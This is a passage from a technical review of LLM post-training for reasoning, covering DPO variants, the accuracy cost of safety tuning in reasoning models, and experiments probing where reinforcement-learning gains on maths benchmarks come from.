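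A more direct test is to add the supervised loss to a method that lacks it. Meng and colleagues did this with SimPO in a later round, where they used a stronger reward model to choose the preferred responses. Llama-3 Instruct scored 55.65% on GSM8K after SimPO alone and 64.06% after SimPO with a supervised loss, so adding the loss recovered just under two-thirds of the 13-point drop.

Part of the drop may come from how the models are tested. Meng and colleagues list mismatched chat templates as a possible cause, along with the training data and settings.

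In *LSC-DPO*, Qu, Han and colleagues (2026) got the opposite result with nearly the same recipe. They trained the Llama-3-8B base model on the same conversation data and then on UltraFeedback. Standard DPO raised its GSM8K score from 49.20% to 54.97%, whereas Meng and colleagues saw it fall from 46.32% to 38.67%. On Qwen3-8B, DPO raised the score from 82.18% to 84.46%.

LSC-DPO, Qu and colleagues' method, changes β during training. DPO weights each pair's update by σ(−βm), where m is the margin, so a pair has less influence as its margin grows. In the example above, the weight drops from 0.5 to 0.27. LSC-DPO aims to hold it near 0.4, which for an average margin of 10 would mean lowering β from 0.1 to about 0.04. Neither LSC-DPO (53.98% for Llama-3 and 84.53% for Qwen3) nor standard DPO lowered GSM8K scores in the same experiment, so controlling β was not needed to prevent a loss.

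The supervised loss doesn't explain the difference either. The three methods in this experiment that use one (CPO, ORPO and SLiC-HF) all lowered Llama-3's score, while most of the others raised it. ORPO, which did best on the two tuned base models in the SimPO comparison, lowered Qwen3-8B's score by 14.7 points.

Training settings may account for some of the disagreement, since Meng and colleagues searched for a separate learning rate for each method and Qu and colleagues used one for all. Neither group isolated the cause. Together, the experiments show that preference tuning on chat data does not have to lower maths scores, but that the choice of method alone is a poor predictor of whether it will.

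### Preference pairs built from maths solutions

Training on maths solutions instead of chat responses would seem to be the obvious fix, but with standard DPO the results are erratic. Xu, Mao and colleagues started from four models that had already had supervised tuning on worked solutions and compared three forms of DPO. These are the GSM8K scores, in per cent:

| Starting model | Before | Standard DPO | Step-DPO | Full-Step-DPO |
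|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaMath-Mistral-7B | 77.7 | 70.7 | 79.6 | 81.4 |
| Llama-3-8B | 78.5 | 62.3 | 80.1 | 82.0 |
| DeepSeekMath-7B | 86.4 | 87.3 | 86.6 | 87.9 |
| Qwen2-7B | 88.3 | 27.3 | 88.4 | 89.3 |

The effect of standard DPO ranged from a gain of 0.9 points to a loss of 61. The 61-point loss, for Qwen2-7B, looks more like a collapsed training run than a typical effect of preference tuning, and a different learning rate or β might have prevented it. Meng and colleagues warn that researchers have often underestimated how much such settings matter, which can make older methods look worse than they are. Llama-3-8B lost 16 points, which is less extreme but still large.

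Step-DPO, an earlier method by Lai and colleagues, compares single steps. The prompt contains the question and the correct steps before the first mistake. The rejected response is the mistaken step, and the preferred response is a correct replacement. Training therefore neither rewards nor penalizes the earlier steps. Step-DPO raised accuracy on GSM8K by 0.1 to 1.9 points.

Full-Step-DPO keeps the whole solutions but weights their steps. A process reward model, which is a model that scores individual steps, gives each step i a score rᵢ between 0 and 1. In a rejected solution, the weight of a step is

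αᵢ = exp(−γrᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(−γrⱼ),

so steps that look wrong count for more. Preferred solutions use the same formula without the minus signs, so steps that look right count for more. Suppose that in the notebook problem the faulty subtraction scores 0.1 and the four correct steps score 0.9. With γ = 0.5, the value Xu, Mao and colleagues used, the subtraction gets a weight of 27% and each correct step gets 18%. The correct steps still take some undeserved blame, but less than before.

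This method raised GSM8K scores by 1.0 to 3.7 points. The step scores may not explain all of its advantage over standard DPO, because with these settings no step can have more than 1.65 times the weight of another in the same solution. The weights also add up to 1 regardless of the number of steps, whereas in standard DPO longer solutions tend to have more influence on the update. That difference could make training more stable even if the step scores were uninformative.

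Xu, Mao and colleagues trained the process reward model without judging each step separately. They sampled 32 solutions per problem and labelled every step of a correct solution 1 and every step of an incorrect one 0. A sound step appears in both correct and incorrect solutions, so its average label is higher than that of a step that appears only in incorrect ones. The same cancelling-out makes whole-solution labels usable when there are enough of them.

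In *PORT*, Lahlou, Abubaker and Hacid (2024) split the GSM8K training solutions into steps. They used each correct step as the preferred response and replaced its digits at random to make the rejected one. The prompt contained the question and all earlier steps, so the two responses differed only in their numbers.

The base model, Falcon2-11B, scored 54.66% on GSM8K. Supervised tuning on the correct steps raised the score to 55.43%, and DPO on the pairs then raised it to 58.91%. On AQuA, a set of algebra questions not in the training data, supervised tuning lowered the score from 31.50% to 30.71%, and DPO then raised it to 35.04%. The DPO gain on AQuA is less certain because it amounts to about 11 of only 254 test questions.

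These pairs are very close to the ones Pal and colleagues warned about, in which the correct and incorrect responses differ by one digit. They may have been harmless here because each response was a single step, so there was little shared text after the changed digits for DPO to make less likely.

When the pairs are whole solutions, the choice of rejected solution matters. Lu and colleagues began with about 600,000 solutions and selected about 10,000 pairs, using automatic checks to compare each solution with a reference, find contradictions between steps, and test the algebra and arithmetic. For the rejected side of each pair, they kept solutions that were mostly sound, such as the one for the notebook problem, and discarded hopeless ones. A control run trained for the same number of steps on random pairs of correct and incorrect solutions.

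| Starting model (1.5 billion parameters) | GSM8K, random pairs | GSM8K, selected pairs | MATH, random pairs | MATH, selected pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 Instruct | +0.7 | +2.3 | −0.8 | +1.9 |
| The same, after supervised maths tuning | +0.8 | +3.8 | −1.1 | +1.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Math Instruct | +0.6 | +2.8 | −0.9 | +1.5 |

The numbers are changes in percentage points, averaged over three to five training runs. Scores had standard deviations of 0.3 to 0.7 points between runs, so the advantage of the selected pairs is probably real. The losses from random pairs are close to the variation between runs in any single row, but they appear in all three models.

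Lu and colleagues think that random pairs hurt performance on MATH because its problems are harder and more varied, which makes the final answer a less reliable sign of whether the reasoning was sound. They also gave their selected pairs different weights in the loss, based partly on how wrong the rejected solution was and how unsure the model was. The experiment therefore doesn't separate the benefit of choosing better pairs from the benefit of weighting them.

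These gains are all much smaller than the 16.8 points that the DPO stage added to the 7B Olmo 3 Instruct model on AIME 2024. Judgements on whole responses can evidently be very useful for long solutions, even though they do not show where the mistake is.

### Safety tuning of reasoning models

Training a model to reason at length can make it less safe. Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) found in *Safety Tax* that s1.1-32B, a version of Qwen-32B-Instruct trained on long worked solutions, gave harmful answers to 60.4% of dangerous requests, compared with 16.7% for the original model.

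They then trained it to refuse, with five passes over 1,000 harmful questions paired with safe answers. They tried two such sets. In DirectRefusal, every answer is a short, fixed line of thought and then a refusal. SafeChain puts a long chain of reasoning from another model before each answer. The table gives the results in per cent. GPQA is a set of graduate-level science questions.

| Model | AIME 2024 | GPQA | MATH-500 | Average | Harmful answers |
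|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 16.67 | 40.40 | 65.20 | 40.76 | 16.7 |
| After reasoning training | 40.00 | 58.59 | 91.60 | 63.40 | 60.4 |
| + DirectRefusal | 13.33 | 35.35 | 48.80 | 32.49 | 0.8 |
| + SafeChain | 30.00 | 51.52 | 87.40 | 56.31 | 30.8 |

DirectRefusal nearly eliminated harmful answers but lowered average accuracy by 30.9 points, which left the model worse at these tests than before it learned to reason at length. SafeChain removed about half of the harmful answers and lowered accuracy by 7.1 points. DirectRefusal probably lowered accuracy more because training on a thousand examples with the same brief thought teaches the model to think briefly about everything, including maths.

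The accuracy lost to this "tax" does not always come with a gain in safety. Huang and colleagues repeated the experiment with two other reasoning models, testing accuracy on GPQA only. Training on SafeChain lowered DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B's accuracy by 1.0 point, or two questions, and reduced its harmful answers from 50.7% to 42.1%. LIMO-32B lost 8.1 points, and its share of harmful answers rose from 29.5% to 30.5%.

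These losses are probably larger than a careful developer would see, because the safety stage used only harmful questions. It included no maths or ordinary text to preserve other abilities, whereas Ouyang and colleagues had mixed in ordinary text for that purpose when training InstructGPT.

### Reducing the safety tax

Huang and colleagues suspected that SafeChain did little damage to the DeepSeek model because a related DeepSeek model had written SafeChain's reasoning. Xie, Huang and colleagues (2026) based a remedy on this idea in *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*. Before tuning, they had the model rewrite the reasoning and answer of each safety example in its own words. They kept the original if the rewrite was too long or only commented on the instructions.

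They tested this on s1.1-7B, whose average over four reasoning benchmarks was 57.8% before safety tuning.

| Safety data | Average after tuning on the original data | Average after tuning on rewritten data |
|---|---|---|
| DirectRefusal | 18.5 | 48.7 |
| STAR-1 | 40.7 | 44.1 |
| R1-ACT | 21.1 | 42.3 |

Rewriting recovered 77% of the loss with DirectRefusal, 58% with R1-ACT and 20% with STAR-1. The model still ended 9 to 16 points below its starting score. Its average score on three safety tests barely changed with STAR-1 and R1-ACT, and fell from 99.5% to 96.3% with DirectRefusal. Xie and colleagues also report that as few as ten examples made the model refuse, so using less safety data may be another way to limit the loss.

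The exact size of these losses is doubtful. The test limited reasoning and answer together to 5,000 tokens, which can cut off long solutions. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 19.2% on MATH-500 in the same evaluation, but a model from the same family with about a fifth as many parameters scored 55.3% on MATH in the experiment by Lu and colleagues, so the grader may have missed many correct answers.

In *Beyond SFT*, Jia, Baracaldo and Liu (2025) replaced supervised safety tuning with reinforcement learning, so the model learned from its own responses to the safety prompts. They used a reward model and a drift penalty, and compared this method with supervised tuning on several datasets. Accuracy is in per cent, and the safety score is the share of dangerous requests refused on AIR-Bench, a safety benchmark.

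| Model and safety tuning | GPQA | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 49.24 | 92.00 | 46.30 | 30.52 | 0.26 |
| + supervised, R2D-R1 data | 46.53 | 86.80 | 39.64 | 29.38 | 0.41 |
| + supervised, STAR-1 data | 47.54 | 91.80 | 46.88 | 31.87 | 0.59 |
| + reinforcement learning | 49.68 | 92.30 | 49.53 | 32.14 | 0.66 |
| Qwen3-8B | 59.53 | 96.40 | 74.22 | 40.57 | 0.40 |
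| + supervised, R2D-R1 data | 51.83 | 91.70 | 60.05 | 36.04 | 0.43 |
| + supervised, STAR-1 data | 59.79 | 95.50 | 74.69 | 42.55 | 0.51 |
| + reinforcement learning | 58.33 | 96.40 | 75.16 | 44.11 | 0.58 |

For the 7B model, reinforcement learning removed the measured loss of accuracy. For Qwen3-8B, only the GPQA score fell, by 1.2 points, or about two questions out of 198. Reinforcement learning also improved safety more than any of the supervised datasets did. But Jia and colleagues tested accuracy only on models of up to 8 billion parameters and on questions with short final answers, so their results don't show that the method would preserve accuracy in a much larger model or in one that has to carry out a long task with tools.

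Supervised tuning did not always lower accuracy much either. Both models that Jia and colleagues trained on STAR-1 kept nearly all of their accuracy, whereas s1.1-7B lost 17 points after training on the same data in the experiment by Xie and colleagues. The experiments used different models, but Jia and colleagues also used a learning rate a tenth as high and allowed answers of up to 32,000 tokens. Before giving up on a safety dataset, a developer could try a lower learning rate and check whether the test's token limit is cutting answers short.

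Jia and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning weakens reasoning less than supervised tuning because it leaves the model more uncertain after words such as "wait" and "alternatively", where its reasoning can branch. On AIME 2024 problems, supervised tuning on STAR-1 reduced the 7B model's average uncertainty at these points from 3.12 to 2.73 bits, while reinforcement learning reduced it only to 3.00. But the supervised model's AIME 2024 score rose slightly, so the explanation doesn't fit the benchmark on which they measured uncertainty.

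A simpler possibility is that both remedies train the model on text close to what it would write anyway, so it can learn to refuse with smaller changes to its other behaviour. This agrees with Xie and colleagues' finding that larger shifts away from the original model's outputs, caused by the safety data, correlated with larger losses in reasoning accuracy.

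## Reinforcement learning on checkable answers: where the gain arises

Reinforcement learning on checkable answers (RLVR) produces some of the largest gains on long problems. It added 20.8 points to the 7B Olmo 3 Instruct model's score on AIME 2024. The gain could come from new abilities or from more reliable use of existing ones, and the score alone can't distinguish between them. One way to test this is to give the base model part of the trained model's behaviour, such as its first word, and measure how much of the gain returns.

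### What the training can reinforce

Many of the models in these experiments learned by GRPO (group relative policy optimisation). For each problem, the model writes a group of responses and a program scores them. Each response i then gets an advantage, which compares its reward with those of the rest of its group:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean reward) / standard deviation of the rewards.

Training makes a response's tokens more likely if the response has a positive advantage and less likely if it has a negative one. Suppose a right answer earns 1, a wrong one earns −1, and two of eight responses are right. The right responses get an advantage of 1.73 and the wrong ones −0.58. If all eight are wrong, their rewards are the same, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem.

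GRPO can only reinforce solutions that the model sometimes finds by itself, which supports the view that it makes existing abilities more reliable. But a model that improves on easier problems may then start to find solutions it couldn't find before, so GRPO may also lead to new abilities.

### The share of the gain recovered

Zhang, Lu and colleagues compared several explanations on one pair of models in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base with GRPO on competition maths, without any supervised tuning first, and tested it on the 120 AIME problems from 2022 to 2025. With 16 responses per problem, training raised pass@1 from 10.00% to 19.32%. They then changed how the base model generates text and calculated the share of the gain that each change recovered:

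R = (changed base − base) / (trained − base).

A change that raised the base model to 14.66% would recover half of the gain. Recovery can exceed 100%, and recoveries from different changes may not add up, since two changes may have little effect separately but a large effect together. Recovery is also noisy when the gain is small. Across repeated runs, the base model's score varied from about 8.2% to 10.3%.

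Some of the reward during training came from the model learning to finish its responses, as the share without a valid answer fell from 40.8% to 2.7%. This explains little of the AIME gain, because only 12.2% of the base model's responses lacked an answer in a separate run on the AIME problems. If those responses had been correct as often as the others, the base model's accuracy would have been about 11.4% instead of 10%.

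### Borrowing the trained model's tokens

In the main experiment, both models receive the same text at every step. If their most probable next tokens match, the program samples a token from the base model as usual. If they differ, the program uses the trained model's most probable token, and both models continue from there.

The trained model supplied only about 4% of the tokens, yet accuracy rose to 18.44%, recovering 90.5% of the gain (95% interval: 77.0% to 108.6%). On MATH-500, the same method recovered all of the gain for this pair, 88.6% of it for Qwen3-8B, and 86.5% for Llama-3.2-3B.

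One AIME problem asks how many pairs of integers x and y between −100 and 100 satisfy 12x² − xy − 6y² = 0. The equation factors into (3x + 2y)(4x − 3y) = 0. The first factor gives 67 pairs and the second gives 51. Both include (0, 0), so the answer is 67 + 51 − 1 = 117. The base model failed all 16 times, and the trained model succeeded 15 times.

With tokens borrowed from the trained model, the base model succeeded 10 times. In one of those responses, it had added 51 and 67 to get 118, and its most probable next token was the start of a new heading. The borrowed token was "Wait" instead. The base model then wrote most of the check itself, found the overlap and answered 117.

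Borrowing a token replaces a random draw with a fixed choice and also makes that choice the trained model's. To separate these two effects, Zhang and colleagues started each response with the trained model's usual first word, "Alright", and used the base model's most probable token wherever the two models later disagreed. This raised the score to 14.74%, about half of the gain. The remaining 3.7 points, which bring the score to 18.44%, depended on using the trained model's later choices.

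The swap also works in reverse. In *Sparse but Critical* (2026), Alibaba's Qwen Pilot Team exchanged tokens between Qwen2.5-32B and two versions of it trained by reinforcement learning, SimpleRL and DAPO. They swapped only where the two models' probabilities differed by more than a set amount. These are the results on AIME 2024:

| Trained version | Model writing most of the text | Tokens swapped per response | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
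|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleRL | Base | 38 (3.9%) | 8.2% | over 25% |
| SimpleRL | Trained | 29 (5.0%) | 25.5% | under 8.3% |
| DAPO | Base | 280 (7.8%) | 8.2% | over 44% |
| DAPO | Trained | 173 (10.1%) | 44.8% | under 8.5% |

Swapping in fewer than 30 tokens from the base model was enough to erase SimpleRL's gain, although most of those tokens looked reasonable in context. Kamijo and colleagues found that tuned models still perform fairly well when words are forced into their output, but these swaps fell exactly where training had changed the model's choice of token, and AIME problems leave less room for error than grade-school ones. Erasing the stronger DAPO version's gain took far more swaps, so a larger gain seems to depend on more token choices.

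The trained models rarely chose a token that the base model ranked low. Where the two models' probabilities differed most, the trained model's first choice was among the base model's top three over 80% of the time for DAPO and over 90% for SimpleRL.

### Why inserting "Wait" is not enough

The trained Qwen3-4B model writes "Wait" about 5.7 times per response, compared with 0.3 for its base model, but inserting the word by rule made the base model less accurate. Zhang and colleagues forced the word whenever the base model began a new heading straight after a formula, and accuracy fell from 10.00% to 4.48%. When they combined a rule for "Wait" with an "Alright" opening, accuracy fell to 0.26%.

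Another rule inserted "Wait" whenever it was among the base model's five most probable tokens. All 282 responses that received six or more insertions were wrong. Some of these responses were probably already going badly, which is why "Wait" kept appearing among the top five, but the rule also lowered overall accuracy to 6.25%.

In 38 successful responses to problems that the base model had failed every time, 74.7% of the replacements that changed the text were ordinary changes of wording, and 2.1% were opening or pause words. A rule based on the most recognisable words therefore misses most of the trained model's contribution, and it cannot be used to determine when a check is needed.

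It is easier to predict where training changes the model's probabilities most than to choose better words at those positions. Given one such position and one ordinary position, a small classifier using only signs of the base model's uncertainty ranked them correctly about 97% of the time or more. But resampling the base model's text at the positions the classifier picked did not raise accuracy.

### Forcing the opening word

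Starting every response with "Alright" and having the base model generate the rest raised AIME accuracy from 10.00% to 13.23%, which was 35% of the gain. Unlike token replacement, this doesn't use the trained model during generation. The later replacements added another 5.2 points.

Part of the opening's effect may come from the prompt. In 42.8% of the responses with borrowed tokens, "Alright" replaced "Assistant", which suggests the base model was continuing the chat template instead of starting an answer. A template better suited to the base model might have raised its score, leaving less room for the opening or the training to improve it.

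Wang and colleagues found a much larger effect. They listed 20 openings that a base model was likely to produce, sampled answers after each one, and chose the opening whose answers agreed most with each other. This required no answer key or trained model. For Olmo-3-7B, the chosen opening was a full stop, two line breaks and "Okay", which raised MATH-500 accuracy from 42% to 78%, compared with 75% for the version trained by reinforcement learning. For Qwen3-14B, starting with "Alright," raised accuracy from 72% to 87%, about the level of its trained version.

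Reinforcement learning had made the same openings more common, raising the probability of Olmo's from 0.14 to 0.65 and of Qwen's from 0.04 to 0.58. When Wang and colleagues forced the opening from the start, the untrained Olmo model was already as accurate as one with about 100 steps of ordinary training, and further training with the opening in place added little.

The opening does more than make responses longer. Olmo's responses grew from about 4,800 to 6,700 tokens with the opening, but some other openings produced responses twice that long that scored lower than responses with no forced opening. The Olmo opening also helped when responses with and without it had the same token limit, for limits of 1,000 and above.

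The effect of "Okay" comes from the training data, where it begins 83% of the synthetic reasoning examples in the middle stage of Olmo's base training. Wang and colleagues replaced "okay" with "chicken" throughout a sample of that data and retrained the model from an earlier checkpoint. When responses started with "Chicken", the retrained model scored 37.2% on MATH-500, compared with 2.4% for a model trained on the unedited data. In effect, the word cues the model to continue a particular kind of document. Inserting "Okay" at the start of the first or second paragraph nearly doubled accuracy, while inserting it at the start of the third to sixth lowered it.

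The difference between 35% and nearly full recovery could have several causes. The models differ in size and pretraining data, and Wang and colleagues trained their Qwen model on the MATH dataset, whereas Zhang and colleagues used harder competition problems. Training on harder problems may teach a model more choices that come after the opening. No experiment has isolated these causes, so the recovery measured on one pair of models is a poor guide to another. Fixing the opening is an easy test, and it is worth running on any new pair.

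### Sharpening the base model's own probabilities

Perhaps reinforcement learning only makes a model favour responses that it already considered likely. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, tested this by changing the sampling rule. If the base model gives a whole response x the probability p(x), their method, power sampling, aims to draw responses in proportion to

p(x)^α, with α > 1.

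With α = 4, a response that was twice as likely as another becomes 16 times as likely.

Power sampling differs from lowering the temperature, which sharpens one token at a time. Suppose the first word "Let" leads to one solution with probability 0.40, and "So" leads to three solutions with probability 0.20 each. Lowering the temperature weights the two words by 0.40⁴ and 0.60⁴, so the model starts with "So" 84% of the time. Power sampling weights them by 0.40⁴ and 3 × 0.20⁴, so the model starts with "Let" 84% of the time. Power sampling therefore favours a first word that leads to one likely solution over a word that leads to several less likely ones.

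Calculating the exact probabilities would require adding up every possible response, so Karan and Du approximate them by repeated revision. The program picks a random position in the text, has the model rewrite everything after it, and accepts the new version x′ in place of the old one x with probability

min{1, [p(x′)^α · q(x | x′)] / [p(x)^α · q(x′ | x)]},

where q is the chance of proposing one version from the other. The program works through the response in blocks, revising each several times before extending the text. With enough revisions, the method would sample from the intended distribution, but long texts can take impractically many.

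Karan and Du report that power sampling nearly matches GRPO on MATH-500 and beats it on HumanEval, which is outside the maths domain of the training. Zhang and colleagues used the same method with α = 4 and got weaker results. These are pass@1 scores, in per cent:

| Benchmark and base model | Greedy | Ordinary sampling | Power sampling | Borrowed tokens | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
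| MATH-500, Qwen3-4B | 71.8 | 71.1 | 73.5 | 85.3 | 84.4 |
| MATH-500, Qwen3-8B | 74.6 | 76.0 | 78.5 | 87.7 | 89.3 |
| MATH-500, Llama-3.2-3B | 46.8 | 46.2 | 49.7 | 57.5 | 59.3 |
| AIME 2024, Qwen3-4B | 16.7 | 10.0 | 9.6 | 23.1 | 23.1 |
| AIME 2024, Qwen3-8B | 20.0 | 20.0 | 16.7 | 27.1 | 26.7 |
| AIME 2025, Qwen3-4B | 13.3 | 9.6 | 13.8 | 21.0 | 22.9 |
| AIME 2025, Qwen3-8B | 23.3 | 20.8 | 20.4 | 25.4 | 26.3 |

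On MATH-500, power sampling recovered between 18% and 27% of the gain. On AIME, it did not reliably beat ordinary sampling, and its one clear improvement only brought it level with greedy decoding. The share of AIME responses without a final answer rose from 12.2% to 22.4%, and the share ending in repetition from 6.7% to 13.1%. Repetition is a risk because a model often assigns high probability to text that repeats what it has just written.

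These results count against simple sharpening as an explanation of gains on hard problems. They don't rule it out, because ten revisions per block may have been too few to reach the intended distribution, and every response had to fit within 8,192 tokens. A more basic difference is that power sampling favours responses to which the base model assigns high probability, even when they are wrong, while reinforcement learning uses an answer key to determine which responses to favour.

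### Rebuilding the gain with steering vectors

Venhoff and colleagues worked with reasoning behaviours instead of individual tokens. Their experiments, described earlier, showed that steering a base model recovered much more of the gain from reinforcement learning than of the gain from imitating another model's solutions. The interpretation of this difference depends on how they built the steering.

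The simplest steering vector is a difference of averages:

u = (mean activation in text that shows a behaviour) − (mean activation in all text).

*Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (2025), an earlier paper from the same group, added such vectors to models trained on DeepSeek-R1's solutions. This made the models backtrack or express uncertainty more often, and subtracting the vectors had the opposite effect. So at least some reasoning behaviours correspond to directions in a model's activations that researchers can strengthen or weaken.

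The later experiment had three stages:

1. To find the behaviours, Venhoff and colleagues averaged the trained model's activations over each sentence of its reasoning. They then trained a sparse autoencoder, a small network that describes each average as a mixture of a few features from a limited set. The sets they selected had 5 to 15 features, which another language model labelled by reading example sentences.
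2. For each behaviour, they trained a vector that pushed the base model towards the trained model's next token at points where the two disagreed.
3. During generation, the base model wrote the text. When the models disagreed on the next token, the autoencoder read the trained model's activations and identified the behaviour, and the program added the matching vector to the base model. A small network set its strength.

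The table shows the percentage of the gain recovered. The Open-Reasoner-Zero (ORZ) models were trained by reinforcement learning alone, and the R1-Distill models were trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1. QwQ-32B was trained by supervised tuning on reasoning examples and then by reinforcement learning.

| Trained model | GSM8K | MATH-500 | Other MATH problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| ORZ-0.5B | 83.0 | 95.3 | 107.4 |
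| ORZ-1.5B | 71.3 | 82.7 | 88.3 |
| ORZ-7B | 87.8 | 49.7 | 49.1 |
| ORZ-32B | 93.6 | 59.8 | 49.2 |
| R1-Distill-1.5B | −3.0 | 5.7 | −8.5 |
| R1-Distill-8B | −3.4 | 1.2 | −5.5 |
| R1-Distill-14B | 22.2 | 18.3 | 15.4 |
| R1-Distill-32B | 31.8 | 14.8 | 12.5 |
| QwQ-32B | 29.1 | 14.3 | 16.3 |

The ORZ results average 76%. Venhoff and colleagues report an average of 11% for the R1-Distill models, which matches the average over the first two benchmarks. Including the third lowers it to about 8%. The ORZ average is much higher either way.

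The fairest comparison is at 32 billion parameters, where ORZ and R1-Distill started from the same Qwen2.5 base model and ended with similar MATH-500 scores (95.8% and 97.5%). Steering recovered 60% of ORZ's gain and 15% of R1-Distill's. Comparisons at smaller sizes are less fair. The two 1.5B models came from different base models, and the distilled one scored 93.4% on MATH-500, compared with 58.6% for the other.

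Because of this gap, Venhoff and colleagues think reinforcement learning mostly teaches a model when to use skills it already has, while distillation (training on a stronger model's solutions) also adds skills. Their view fits how the methods work, since reinforcement learning rewards the model's own attempts, whereas distillation trains it on steps it might never have tried.

But on the two sets of MATH problems, steering recovered less than the average, only about half of the gain for the 7B and 32B ORZ models. The rest of the gain could come from new skill, or from more precise timing than a dozen or so vectors can convey.

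Control runs on two ORZ models suggest that both the vectors and the timing matter, though not equally. The full method recovered about 77% of the gain on GSM8K and MATH-500. Adding a vector for a random behaviour recovered 20% to 28%, and steering in random directions made the models worse. Steering at random positions recovered nothing for the 1.5B model but 28% for the 32B model, so over a third of the larger model's benefit did not depend on timing.

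The low figures for distillation may also reflect the method. The R1-Distill-32B pair received steering at about 23% of tokens, twice the share for ORZ-32B, perhaps because R1's style differs more from the base model's. If so, a small set of vectors trained to match the next token could have much of its effect on wording.

Imitation changes token probabilities at more positions than reinforcement learning does. In *Sparse but Critical*, the probabilities barely changed at over 83% of positions after DAPO and over 98% after SimpleRL. Supervised tuning of the same base model changed them at far more positions, throughout the response. We would expect this wider change if distillation adds skills, but copying another model's style would also produce it.

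### Why a few changes can involve a lot of learning

*Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (2026) goes further and concludes from the sparse changes that reinforcement learning selects among existing options and does not teach new capabilities. The base model can write most of a correct solution, but this doesn't show that the training taught it little.

In both token replacement and steering, the trained model processes the whole text at every step. It can use everything it learned to determine when to supply a token, which it does for about 4% of them. In the response to the problem with overlapping families, it supplied 84 of the 2,085 tokens, including the "Wait" just after the solution reached the wrong total.

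Each token borrowed from the trained model also changes what comes after it. With these tokens, the average AIME response from Qwen3-4B-Base grew from 3,248 tokens to 6,217, close to the trained model's 6,504. The base model sampled the other 96% of tokens from its own probabilities, but those probabilities depended on text the trained model had already changed.

The base model may still have been unlikely to make the same choices. Suppose a response needs 38 particular tokens, the average number required for SimpleRL's gain. If the base model picks each with a probability of 90%, it will pick all 38 only 1.8% of the time. At 30% each, the chance is about one in 10²⁰. Real problems have many good solutions, so the model doesn't need one exact sequence, but a series of individually plausible choices can still be very unlikely as a whole.

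Methods that work without the trained model are better evidence that the learning was simple. The clearest case is a fixed opening, because one or two tokens contain almost no information about a particular problem. For Olmo-3-7B, a fixed opening matched the trained model's performance, so most of the measured gain probably came from starting in the right mode. The model's later choices still need an explanation in cases where the opening recovers only 35% of the gain.

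*Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* also describes a substitute for reinforcement learning, ReasonMaxxer, which fine-tunes the base model on its own responses, only at points where its predictions are uncertain. On maths benchmarks, the resulting models match or beat models trained by reinforcement learning, and the training takes far less data and computing. This is good evidence that the usual training is wasteful for this purpose. But ReasonMaxxer still trains the model to make better choices, so its results don't show that the base model could already identify them.

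### New activity inside the network

In *Thinking Sparks!*, Park, Jeong and Kang (2025) looked instead for changes inside the model. They studied attention heads, the components that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones, and traced which heads influenced the output of a base model and of its tuned versions. They called a head "emergent" if it influenced the output only after tuning. Such a head already exists in the base model, so "emergent" refers to its new use.

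When Park and colleagues tuned Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on worked solutions, many attention heads emerged, about half of them within the first 100 steps, and most stayed active. With GRPO, fewer emerged, and they appeared and disappeared as the reward rose and fell. Park and colleagues interpret this as a search for small, useful adjustments, which agrees with the evidence from token probabilities. The pattern held less well for Llama-3.2-1B, where GRPO activated many heads after step 500. They suggest that a model that is weaker at maths has to develop broader skills, which would mean that reinforcement learning affects base models differently.

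Switching off the emergent heads gave mixed results. In the 1.5B model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, it lowered the AIME 2025 score from 26.6% to 16.6%, a loss of three problems out of 30. In the 7B version, it raised the AIME 2024 score from 40.0% to 53.3%. If these heads held the new reasoning skill, switching them off should not have raised the 7B model's score.

The method for identifying the heads adds to the doubt. It contrasted typical openings of the two models' answers, such as "To determine" and "Okay, so I have this problem", so some emergent heads may reflect the style of an opening more than the reasoning after it.

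### Training 13 numbers

If reinforcement learning mainly redirects existing abilities, a very small change to the weights might be enough. Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, tested how small. Their method, TinyLoRA, changes each weight matrix W to

W + UΣ(v₁P₁ + v₂P₂ + …)Vᵀ.

U, Σ and V describe the strongest directions in W, and the P matrices are random and fixed. Training adjusts only the numbers v₁, v₂ and so on, which many layers can share.

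Reinforcement learning that tuned 13 parameters, 26 bytes in total, raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's score on GSM8K from 76% to 91%. Supervised tuning of the same 13 parameters reached 83%. With 120 parameters, reinforcement learning reached 95% and supervised tuning reached 84%.

Morris and colleagues attribute the difference to what each method has to learn. A worked solution contains thousands of details, and supervised tuning treats them all as equally important. A right-or-wrong reward carries at most one bit per response, but that bit reflects only what affects the score. Details unrelated to success vary from one response to the next, and their effects tend to cancel out.

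Twenty-six bytes is far too little to store a method for solving word problems, so the ability must have come from the existing weights. Morris and colleagues suggest that the update may change the model's style, for instance by making it write longer solutions. But the update was applied to an instruct model, so some of the ability may come from earlier tuning rather than pretraining.

The 15-point gain on GSM8K probably overstates the improvement in reasoning as well. In a second experiment, which used harder training problems, the same model scored 88.2% on GSM8K before training, and training 13 parameters raised its score only to 91.8%. The 76% starting score in the first experiment may therefore reflect a problem with the prompt or answer format that a little training could fix.

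Harder tests better show how much small updates can achieve. Across six maths benchmarks, the model averaged 40.3% before training, 50.1% with 13 trained numbers, 53.2% with 196, and 55.2% when reinforcement learning could change all 7.6 billion weights. Training 13 numbers therefore recovered about two-thirds of the full gain, and training 196 recovered 87%. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, training 196 numbers recovered only 29% of the gain, and training 392 recovered 70%.

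Training fewer than five parameters barely improved Llama models on GSM8K, and they generally needed about ten times as many trained parameters as Qwen models to reach the same score. Qwen's pretraining may have included similar problems, which would leave less for reinforcement learning to add. How well a tiny update works is therefore good evidence of how prepared a model was for a given kind of problem, but weaker evidence of what reinforcement learning can teach in general.

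## When many attempts are allowed: how tuning narrows the range of answers

A tuned model usually beats its base model when each gets one attempt per problem. With dozens or hundreds of attempts, the base model can do better because its answers vary more.

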